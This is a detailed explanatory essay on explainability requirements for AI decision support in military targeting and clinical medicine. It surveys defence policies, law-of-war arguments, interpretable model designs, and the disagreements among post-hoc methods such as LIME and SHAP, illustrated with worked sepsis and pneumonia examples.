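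The new directive was due by 3 September 2026, but there seems to have been no public report of one by early December. That is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it had also kept quiet about the targeting doctrine until a journalist saw it. It is not known whether the revision exists or whether it keeps the explainability clause, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

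Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law and require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". This comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to requiring an explanation of why a system chose a particular target. Recording the logic is easy when a system follows written rules, but it is hard to define what such a record would be for a neural network, where an accurate one might consist of millions of numbers. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

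### What allies and the Red Cross ask for

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including "explainability and traceability". This principle commits members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. It is close to the American principle of 2020 but adds the word "explainability". NATO lets each member decide what is appropriate, and the principle does not specify who must understand an individual output.

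Britain's policy goes further on this point. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in 2024, tells defence teams how to apply five ethical principles the ministry set out two years earlier. Under the principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", which include nominated targets. Designers must build in the means for them to do so. The rules cover AI across defence, so they apply to decision support software as well as weapons. But the ministry has said that absolute transparency about how every system works is neither desirable nor practicable, and the word "appropriately" leaves its teams plenty of discretion.

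The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, took a firmer position on weapons in 2021, when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This standard applies to a weapon's effects, such as what it will hit and when, so an opaque model could still meet it if its behaviour were predictable enough. The ICRC has not proposed a similar ban for decision support. It wants these tools to support human judgement without replacing it, and warns that speed and automation bias can undermine that judgement even when a person formally approves each attack.

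The European Union has left the regulation of military AI to its member states. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A hospital's sepsis alarm will therefore have to meet the Act's duties on transparency and human oversight, while a military system that ranks people to attack will not. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act could apply to an army's image-analysis tool if the border police began using it.

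### From the law of war to a need for reasons

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law. None of these rules mentions software or explanations, so the case for explainability has to start from the duties they place on people.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it turns out not to be.

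Commanders have to make these judgements before they know the result, so courts assess them by what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. In the *Galić* case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information.

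A recommendation from a decision support system is part of the information that a commander must use reasonably. That means giving it the right weight, which is difficult without knowing what it rests on. Suppose the software marks a house as a command post because of heavy radio traffic, and an analyst separately reports heavy radio traffic from the same house. A commander who does not know what the software used will think that two sources agree, when both rely on the same evidence. The software may also have relied on week-old data, or on a pattern that fits a taxi office equally well. On this argument, a commander who cannot find this out has not made a reasonable judgement, and so needs an explanation.

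The final step of the argument is too strong if it means that every recommendation needs an explanation. Commanders have long relied on sensors and informants whose workings they could not describe. Test results may be enough to show how often a system is wrong, and a second source can confirm a target without anyone looking inside the model. If Maven marks an object as a tank, a drone operator can look at the object, which satisfies the duty to verify better than a chart of the pixels that influenced the model would.

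The argument for requiring interpretability is much stronger when nobody can check the answer independently. An officer can't independently check a Lavender-style score, because it rests on inferences from a person's behaviour. Proportionality is harder still, because the commander has to compare civilian harm with military advantage. A target ranked third out of 50 might be valuable, easy to hit or similar to earlier targets. The commander can't use the ranking to judge military advantage without knowing which of these it measures.

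A recommendation can also become outdated between approval and attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers searching for them one by one. An explanation that recorded what the approval depended on (these tanks, together, in this place) would at least make it easier to see that those conditions no longer held.

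### Wood's objection and humans as handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that militaries and the ICRC expect too much of explainability. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand is irrelevant to them. Most of the rest use fairly simple models that engineers can explain easily. For opaque systems, Wood thinks explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while the soldiers using them gain more from good teamwork between human and machine. Explanations might even do harm by leading soldiers to think that an explainable system is less likely to make mistakes.

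Wood does not oppose research on explanation. His warning gets some support from the civilian experiment in which explanations made people more likely to agree with advice, whether it was right or wrong. His claim that most military AI is simple looks weaker now that the Pentagon is building networks of AI agents to support commanders.

A 2026 proposal to treat humans as handlers develops the alternative of basing trust in opaque systems on experience and training with them. A dog handler cannot know exactly what the dog smelled, but after months of work together knows when to believe it. In the same way, a targeting officer might learn that a system is good with armoured vehicles in open country and poor with trucks in towns. This knowledge comes from errors the officer has seen, so it does not depend on an explanation that may be unfaithful.

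Judging a system's reliability from experience depends on the officer seeing its errors and on exercises resembling the real operation. Suppose a system correctly flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. In an exercise with 100 of each, it flags 90 fighters and one civilian, so about 99% of its flags are right. The officer then uses it in a district with 500 fighters and 99,500 civilians. It flags 450 fighters and 995 civilians, so about 31% of its flags are right. The system has not changed, but the officer's experience from the exercise is now badly misleading. After a strike the unit may never learn whom it hit, so the officer might not discover the problem for a long time.

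The best argument for making explainability a priority again is that the law requires a judgement about a particular attack, while training gives the officer a sense of how often the system is right. An explanation of the individual flag could inform that judgement. It would also help when an enemy changes its habits or a software update changes the model, because past experience is least reliable then. Even *Defining Autonomy*, which urges US forces to adopt autonomy faster, calls for evaluation that shows how a system behaves and where it fails, and approves of tools that trace how a model reached a decision.

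Such tools help only if the trace is faithful, and a false one could give the officer the misplaced confidence that Wood fears. Officers need training in either case, to learn what they can and cannot infer from an explanation. The White House memorandum orders a curriculum on AI for national security staff that covers the limitations of current systems. The Pentagon office that shares the job of teaching people about responsible AI has three of its 10 posts filled, and officials there told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

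## Designing for explanation from the start

An organisation can buy a decision support system first and look for a way to explain it later, or it can make explanation an architectural requirement from the start. Such a requirement limits which models the developers can choose and determines what data they keep, what the interface shows and which tests the system must pass before the buyer accepts it. Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026), in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, warn that introducing explainability late can affect the choice of model and the architecture. They don't measure the cost, but replacing a model means training and validating a new one, and a medical device may also need another regulatory review.

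*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows a Norwegian team that used videos of infants to build a model that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. Researchers tried to explain the model only after finishing and testing it, and their methods did not satisfy the clinicians. A graph of the model's risk score for each five-second stretch of video did work, and it let clinicians replay the stretches with high scores.

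For one infant, the score rose near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy, and could compare their own assessment with the model's. But nothing showed that the fist had raised the score. Because the graph plotted the model's own outputs, it accurately showed when the score rose, but not why. The team was also lucky that its model could score short stretches of video, since a single score for the whole video would have left nothing to plot.

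### One recommendation, from sensor to screen

A targeting officer might ask why software marked the house in the earlier example as a command post. It did so because of heavy radio traffic, which consisted of intercepted signals, each with a time, a place and a receiver. If the software stores only a daily total for each building, nobody can later find out whether all the traffic came from one receiver. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a single sensor can flood a data stream and skew the output, and that users must be told when data is skewed.

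Medical databases lose information in the same way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used pneumonia records in which 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant either that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. No explanation method can separate the two groups afterwards. The remedy is data lineage, a record of where each value came from and how it was changed. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) calls data lineage critical.

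Engineers next turn the intercepts into features, the numbers the model receives. They might combine the length, frequency and timing of messages into one "communications score". Telling the officer that this score mattered most helps little unless the system has kept a link from the score to the intercepts.

A feature may also be a consequence of what the model is supposed to predict. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to detect past heart attacks from a US health survey. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Removing two features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. In the house example, the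 equivalent would be a record that someone had already sent a drone to watch it. A tester can spot such a feature if the explanation gives it a meaningful name, but not if it appears as "feature 212".

The model then combines the features into a score. An engineer can see exactly how much the radio traffic added to the score if the model is readable, but can only estimate it if the model is opaque.

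*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) lists a dedicated component for producing explanations as a basic requirement. This component needs access to the model and the exact inputs. A supplier that sells only a remote service that returns a score may not provide them. Producing explanations also takes time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested foundation models, which are large models trained in advance on many other tables of data. The strongest took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, or about 13 milliseconds each. Some post-hoc methods rerun the model thousands of times on altered inputs, and 2,000 runs at that rate would take about 26 seconds for one person. The readable model scored all 88,413 people in a tenth of a second.

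Finally, the wording on the screen affects what the officer understands. Probasco and colleagues compare two messages about unrest. One gives a 90% chance of an uprising, and the other reports that unrest followed in 90% of past cases where three named indicators appeared. A commander who reads the second message can ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. But designers can write the second message only if the system has kept the indicators and the past cases.

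### Turning "explainable" into something testable

The European Defence Agency's paper requires all AI systems to provide "observability, predictability, explainability, and directability" at every level of the organisation that uses them. A contractor could claim that almost any system meets this requirement. The same paper criticises general lists of desirable qualities for not telling developers what to build.

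*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) presents a guideline for writing explainability requirements, based on earlier research, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. It calls for measurable criteria and advises against words such as "appropriate", "suitable" and "relevant". Directive 3000.09 and the NATO and British policies rely heavily on such words. They may be unavoidable in a policy that covers thousands of systems, but someone has to replace them with measurable criteria before a contract is signed.

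*In Terms of Explainability* gives a useful template: a system must be explainable to a particular group, in a particular context, with respect to a particular thing. Adding a time limit and a pass mark makes it testable. For the flagged house, "shall be explainable" might become:

- When the system nominates a building, the screen shows the three sources that raised its score most, the age of each, and any expected source that was missing.
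- Within 60 seconds, a trained targeting officer can use that screen to say whether any source is duplicated or out of date. Officers answer correctly for at least 90% of 50 test nominations, 15 of which contain such a fault.
- When testers remove the source listed first and rerun the model, the score falls more than when they remove any other source, in at least 95% of a separate set of nominations without duplicated sources.

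The figures are illustrative, and a real programme would set them according to the harm a mistake could cause. An officer who found no fault in any nomination would score 70% and fail. But testing officers is not enough, because they could pass with a list that described the sources accurately but was wrong about which ones affected the model's score. The list can be checked against the model by ablation, which means removing an input to see whether the output changes. The ablation test leaves out duplicated sources because removing one copy may not change the output while the other remains.

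It is hard to write requirements for explanations by asking users what they want. Obaidi and colleagues note that people tend to say yes when asked if they would like an explanation, because the drawbacks don't occur to them. The Norwegian clinicians could not say in advance what they needed. One asked to see what the model had seen only when it gave an infant a 1% risk and she was slightly worried. It therefore makes sense to decide early on what is hard to change later, such as the type of model and the data to keep, and to work out the display through trials with users.

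### Additive models

A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. With terms for pairs of inputs, the formula for a risk *p* is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log odds, a scale for risk on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data for one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, and can be drawn as a heat map. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a leading version, the explainable boosting machine developed at Microsoft Research.

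A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the corresponding contribution on the vertical one. Contributions above zero raise the risk. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50, nothing at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. With a baseline of −2.2, which is a risk of about 10%, an 86-year-old with that fever and no other contributions would score about −0.85, a risk of 30%. The model calculates the risk with the same sum, so the explanation necessarily matches how the model produced its prediction.

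The larger a model is, the less of it a person can read. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of its 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs, so a doctor could look through all of them. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, and for each patient they showed the six that contributed most to the risk. These six contributions are exact but make up only part of the calculation.

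### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s an American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another method produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

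Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The model was trained on the recorded deaths but did not account for the effect of that care. If a hospital had used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home the patients who most needed intensive care.

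The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose to use logistic regression on patients, although it was less accurate. It had learned this pattern too, but they could see the coefficient responsible and change it.

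Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma effect appeared as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A readable model can expose a strange pattern, but finding its cause takes medical knowledge and often more data.

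Deleting a term may not remove its effect either, because other inputs can carry the same information. In the heart-attack survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that their additive model detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points. Also adjusting the baseline for each sex cut the gap to about one point. The model's readability helped the researchers see where the gap came from, but setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced it just as much, even on an opaque model.

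### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules read from the top, and the first rule that fits decides the output. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found the list by searching for one that made few errors and had few rules.

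With a rule list, an operator can see which rule applied and check the facts behind it. But the cut-offs are abrupt, so the prediction for a man with no earlier offences flips on his 21st birthday. Rule lists suit decisions that already have agreed cut-offs, such as those covered by many clinical guidelines. An additive model's curves are usually better when risk changes gradually.

### Concept bottleneck models

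Additive models and rule lists need inputs that are individually meaningful, which pixels are not. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first predicts concepts that people have named, and a second, usually simpler model predicts the outcome from those concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where x is the input, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted outcome.

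In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. If the model detects a spur that isn't there, a radiologist can correct the concept and get a new grade. A military version might identify tracks, a turret and a gun barrel before classifying an object as a tank, and an officer could check each one against the picture. Nobody can follow how the network recognises the turret, so only the step from the concepts to the final classification can be understood.

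Even that part can mislead, because many of these models pass on each concept as a probability whose exact value can carry extra information. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a probability of 0.91 in X-rays from a specialist clinic, whose patients tend to have worse arthritis, and 0.87 in X-rays from elsewhere. The screen correctly shows "bone spurs: yes" for both, but the second model has learned to give the higher value a worse grade. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, call this leakage, because predictive signals bypass the bottleneck. The radiologist sees a plausible explanation that omits the clinic's effect on the grade. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage also makes it harder to intervene. A radiologist who overwrites the 0.91 also erases the hidden signal, so the grade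 may change for a reason nobody can see.

Checking that the concepts are correct does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one predictor on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concepts, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome. If the predictor trained on predicted concepts performs better, those predictions must contain extra information.

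*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, using a single training run. Two elaborate versions leaked about twice as much information about the outcome as the standard one. A fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. A buyer who asked only for a low leakage score could end up with a model whose displayed concepts do not affect its recommendation.

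Developers can force each concept to be a yes or no, which removes the extra information hidden in decimal scores. But this also discards uncertainty about whether a concept is present, and accuracy may suffer if the list of concepts is incomplete. Other designs deliberately add a side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes versions in which the final predictor can use information from the input that bypasses the concepts. The concepts then explain only part of the output.

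Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images. For X-rays this takes radiologists' time, and for military images it takes analysts with security clearance. An enemy may field equipment that the list of concepts does not cover.

### Rudin's argument and the accuracy gap

In a 2019 article, Rudin urges developers to build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful measurements in a table, although many developers believe that readable models would be less accurate. Developers who can read a model also find mistakes in their data, and correcting these can make the model more accurate. Rudin adds that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable.

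Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Even the milder rule would let a hospital or defence ministry see how much accuracy it gained by accepting a black box.

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, and the explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC. However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap in favour of an opaque model.

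| Test | AUC of additive model | AUC of best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Past heart attacks, without the two leaking features (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Average of 40 datasets (*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*) | 0.919 | 0.917 |
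| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The gap in the last row means that the additive model puts about 1.7 more pairs of cases in every 100 in the wrong order, which could matter in a large screening programme. Contrary to Rudin, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* concludes that a developer can keep the accurate black box and lose little by explaining it afterwards. But its evidence shows how well the explanations capture the model's predictions overall, and an operator needs the explanation to be right for the patient or target on the screen.

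Readable models also become less accurate when developers insist on very short ones. In the test on 40 datasets, two designs that were more compact scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points (on a scale of 100) below the leading methods. Methods designed to produce sparse models also took significantly longer to train in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets.

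None of these comparisons covers images or free text, where Rudin's case is weaker. A concept bottleneck can help with images if experts can name and label the right concepts. No readable model comes close to a large language model at drafting a plan from written reports. Rudin's case is strongest for risk scores calculated from patient records. It may also apply to a score like Lavender's, whose reported inputs could be columns in a table.

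### Whether readable models help people notice errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested how people use a readable model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the weight the model gave each input, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

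Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, such as overpricing a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers think the extra numbers overloaded them.

These participants, too, were lay people with little at stake. The experts who found the asthma rule were studying a whole model before anyone used it, while an operator has one case and little time. Readable models therefore have a better record of helping developers and testers than of helping operators. An operator's screen might work better if it pointed out the three bathrooms first and kept the weights one click away, but developers would have to test that with planted errors too.

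## Explaining a black-box model after the fact, and testing the explanation

A hospital that already owns an opaque model, or needs one because its data are images or free text, has to rely on post-hoc explanation. The common methods change the model's inputs or measure how sensitive its output is to them. Different methods can give different explanations for the same patient's result. This is easiest to see on a model small enough to check by hand.

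Suppose a sepsis alert has three inputs, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if not. L is high lactate, a blood result that tends to rise in severe sepsis. H is a fast heart rate, and A means that a doctor has already ordered an antibiotic. The model calculates:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.1H + 0.4LA

The alert sounds when the risk is above 0.5. The last term adds 0.4 only if the patient has high lactate and an antibiotic order, so a patient with all three inputs at 1 has a risk of 0.8. Because this model is readable, anyone can check each method's output against it.

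In ablation, the simplest method, a tester sets one input to 0 and recalculates the risk. The risk falls by 0.6 without the high lactate, by 0.4 without the antibiotic order, and by 0.1 without the fast heart rate. These falls add up to 1.1, but the patient's risk is only 0.7 higher than that of someone with none of the three. Ablation counts 0.4 twice because lactate and the antibiotic order add that amount jointly, and removing either one eliminates it. Attribution methods differ mostly in how they divide joint effects like this one.

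### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of a patient's record, each with some inputs switched off, and runs the opaque model on every copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

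Three inputs allow only eight different copies. Suppose LIME uses each copy once, and a copy counts a quarter as much for every input switched off. The best-fitting sum then gives lactate a weight of 0.52, the antibiotic 0.32 and heart rate 0.10. It puts this patient's risk at 0.784, close to the true 0.8, but gives a patient with none of the three an impossible risk of −0.156. LIME is not meant to be accurate for such a distant case, but a doctor who took the weights as general facts about the model would be misled.

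The weights also depend on which copies LIME treats as nearby. If all eight copies count equally, the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If copies with more than one change hardly count, the weights approach the ablation results of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. No fact about sepsis determines which setting a developer should use. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, warns that a poor choice can make LIME pick up noise.

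LIME has been useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. They also point out that a list of patches cannot explain some image models, such as one that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture has a brown tint.

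### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a prediction, the inputs are the players and the winnings are the difference between this patient's risk and the risk of a reference case, known as the baseline. Imagine starting from the baseline and adding the patient's inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, input *i* receives:

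φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that does not include *i*, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have been added. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*, and the second is the change in the model's output when *i* is added to them.

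With all inputs at 0, the baseline risk is 0.1. Adding the lactate input before the antibiotic input raises the risk by 0.2. Adding it afterwards raises the risk by 0.6, because it also triggers the joint term. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so lactate's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The antibiotic input adds 0.4 if it comes after lactate and nothing if it comes before, so its value is 0.2. Heart rate always adds 0.1. The three values total 0.7, which is the difference between 0.8 and the baseline risk.

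Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that sum to the prediction, give an absent input no credit, and never reduce an input's credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that a LIME-style regression yields Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way, which differs from LIME's default weighting.

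The proof makes SHAP look more authoritative than it is. It shows that SHAP's division is the only one that follows those rules, but not that such a division answers a doctor's question. For example, a doctor can't use the 0.2 to work out whether the alert would have sounded without the antibiotic order. Subtracting it from 0.8 leaves 0.6, which is still above the threshold, but the model's actual output without the order is 0.4.

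### Heat maps for images

A heat map colours an image to show which parts supposedly mattered to the model. The basic version uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. When a network is already certain, small changes barely move the output, so even decisive pixels can have gradients near zero.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and changing it into the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the real image therefore scores zero, even if the network recognised a vehicle by its dark shadow.

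The two methods give different results on the sepsis formula if its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. For this patient, the gradient is 0.6 for lactate, 0.4 for the antibiotic and 0.1 for heart rate, the same values as ablation. Integrated Gradients gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the same values as SHAP.

Other methods modify the gradient to make the heat map clearer. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the gradients at a late layer, where the network has combined pixels into larger patterns. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which gives a sharp map. Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of the image the network was sensitive to. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lung cannot tell from the map whether the network responded to a tumour or to the tube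 next to it.

### Counterfactual explanations

For a counterfactual explanation, developers usually look for the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. Either of two changes would have silenced the sepsis alert. The predicted risk would have been 0.2 with normal lactate and 0.4 without the antibiotic order. A normal heart rate alone would have left it at 0.7, and the alert would still have sounded.

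The second counterfactual exposes a serious fault. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so A reflects what the doctor already suspects. Of the eight combinations of inputs, only the two with both high lactate and an antibiotic order trigger the alert. An early-warning system would most help a patient with high lactate and a fast heart rate whom nobody yet suspects of having an infection, but that patient gets a score of 0.4 and no alert. When the alert does sound, the doctor may take it as independent support for their suspicion, even though it depends partly on the order they placed because of that suspicion.

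The SHAP values hint at this, because a weight of 0.2 on an antibiotic order should make a tester suspicious. But a busy doctor might think an antibiotic order belongs in any account of sepsis. The counterfactual is harder to misread. However, a developer who shows only one counterfactual could choose the one about lactate, which is true and medically sensible but hides the problem. The explanations that the EU Court of Justice suggested for credit scores have the same weakness.

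Counterfactuals describe the model, not the patient's body. Cancelling the antibiotic would silence the alert but might kill the patient. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) tested explanations with ten clinicians, including a statement that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce risk by 15%. The statement describes only how the model's output changes when someone edits the cholesterol value, though it reads like a forecast of what treatment would achieve. Measuring the treatment's effect would take a trial or a careful causal study.

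### Choices that change the answer

In their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on assumptions that users rarely see. The baseline is one of the most important. Suppose the hospital's baseline is someone with normal lactate and heart rate who is already on an antibiotic, as many people in intensive care are. That person's risk is also 0.1, so there is still 0.7 to divide. Lactate now receives 0.6 and the antibiotic nothing, because both people have an antibiotic order. If the baseline is instead someone who has only high lactate, the antibiotic receives 0.4 and lactate nothing.

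| Method, for the same patient and model | Lactate | Heart rate | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LIME, each change cutting the weight to a quarter | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| SHAP, baseline with all inputs at 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, baseline with only an antibiotic order | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline with only high lactate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

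All five rows are calculated correctly. If an explanation screen omits the baseline, the doctor cannot tell which question the explanation answers. A developer could also remove the embarrassing weight on the antibiotic just by choosing the fourth row.

When inputs are correlated, the result also depends on whether the calculation is interventional or conditional. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have high lactate, that its doctors order antibiotics for exactly those patients, and that half of all patients have a fast heart rate, independently of the other two inputs. The average risk is then 0.45, leaving 0.35 to divide among the three inputs. An interventional calculation varies each input as if it were unrelated to the others, and gives lactate 0.20 and the antibiotic order 0.10. This requires running the model on patients with an antibiotic order and normal lactate, who don't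 exist in this hospital. A conditional calculation uses only realistic patients, and gives lactate and the antibiotic order 0.15 each because they always occur together. Both calculations give heart rate 0.05.

The conditional version keeps the combinations of inputs realistic, but it can give credit to an input that the model ignores. If the record also had a tick box for "infection suspected" that always matched the antibiotic order, the tick box would receive credit even if the model never used it. The interventional version is therefore usually better for a tester who wants to know what the software uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their practical approximation assumes that the inputs are independent, so "SHAP values" can mean different things in two products.

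Explanations also depend on sampling. The pneumonia model in the previous section had 46 inputs, which allow about 70 trillion combinations of present and absent, so LIME and most versions of SHAP try a random selection. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much explanations changed when numerical inputs were grouped into bins. With three equal-width bins, about 5% of SHAP's total credit typically shifted between inputs, enough to reorder the middle of the list but not the top. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeated runs of LIME. A doctor comparing LIME charts from two different days could not tell a real change from this random variation.

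Free text makes sampling harder because deleting words at random produces broken sentences. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) points out that models still make confident predictions from such text. LIME then bases its explanation partly on the model's predictions for notes that no clinician would write.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists were concerned when methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Differences in the numbers alone did not concern them, since LIME and SHAP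 use different scales.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records from the COMPAS rearrest score, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. Among the 11 top-rated words in short news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement on individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

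Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. If specialists choose this way, a nurse or targeting officer cannot be expected to do better. Showing them explanations from two methods together would probably just leave them to resolve any conflict themselves.

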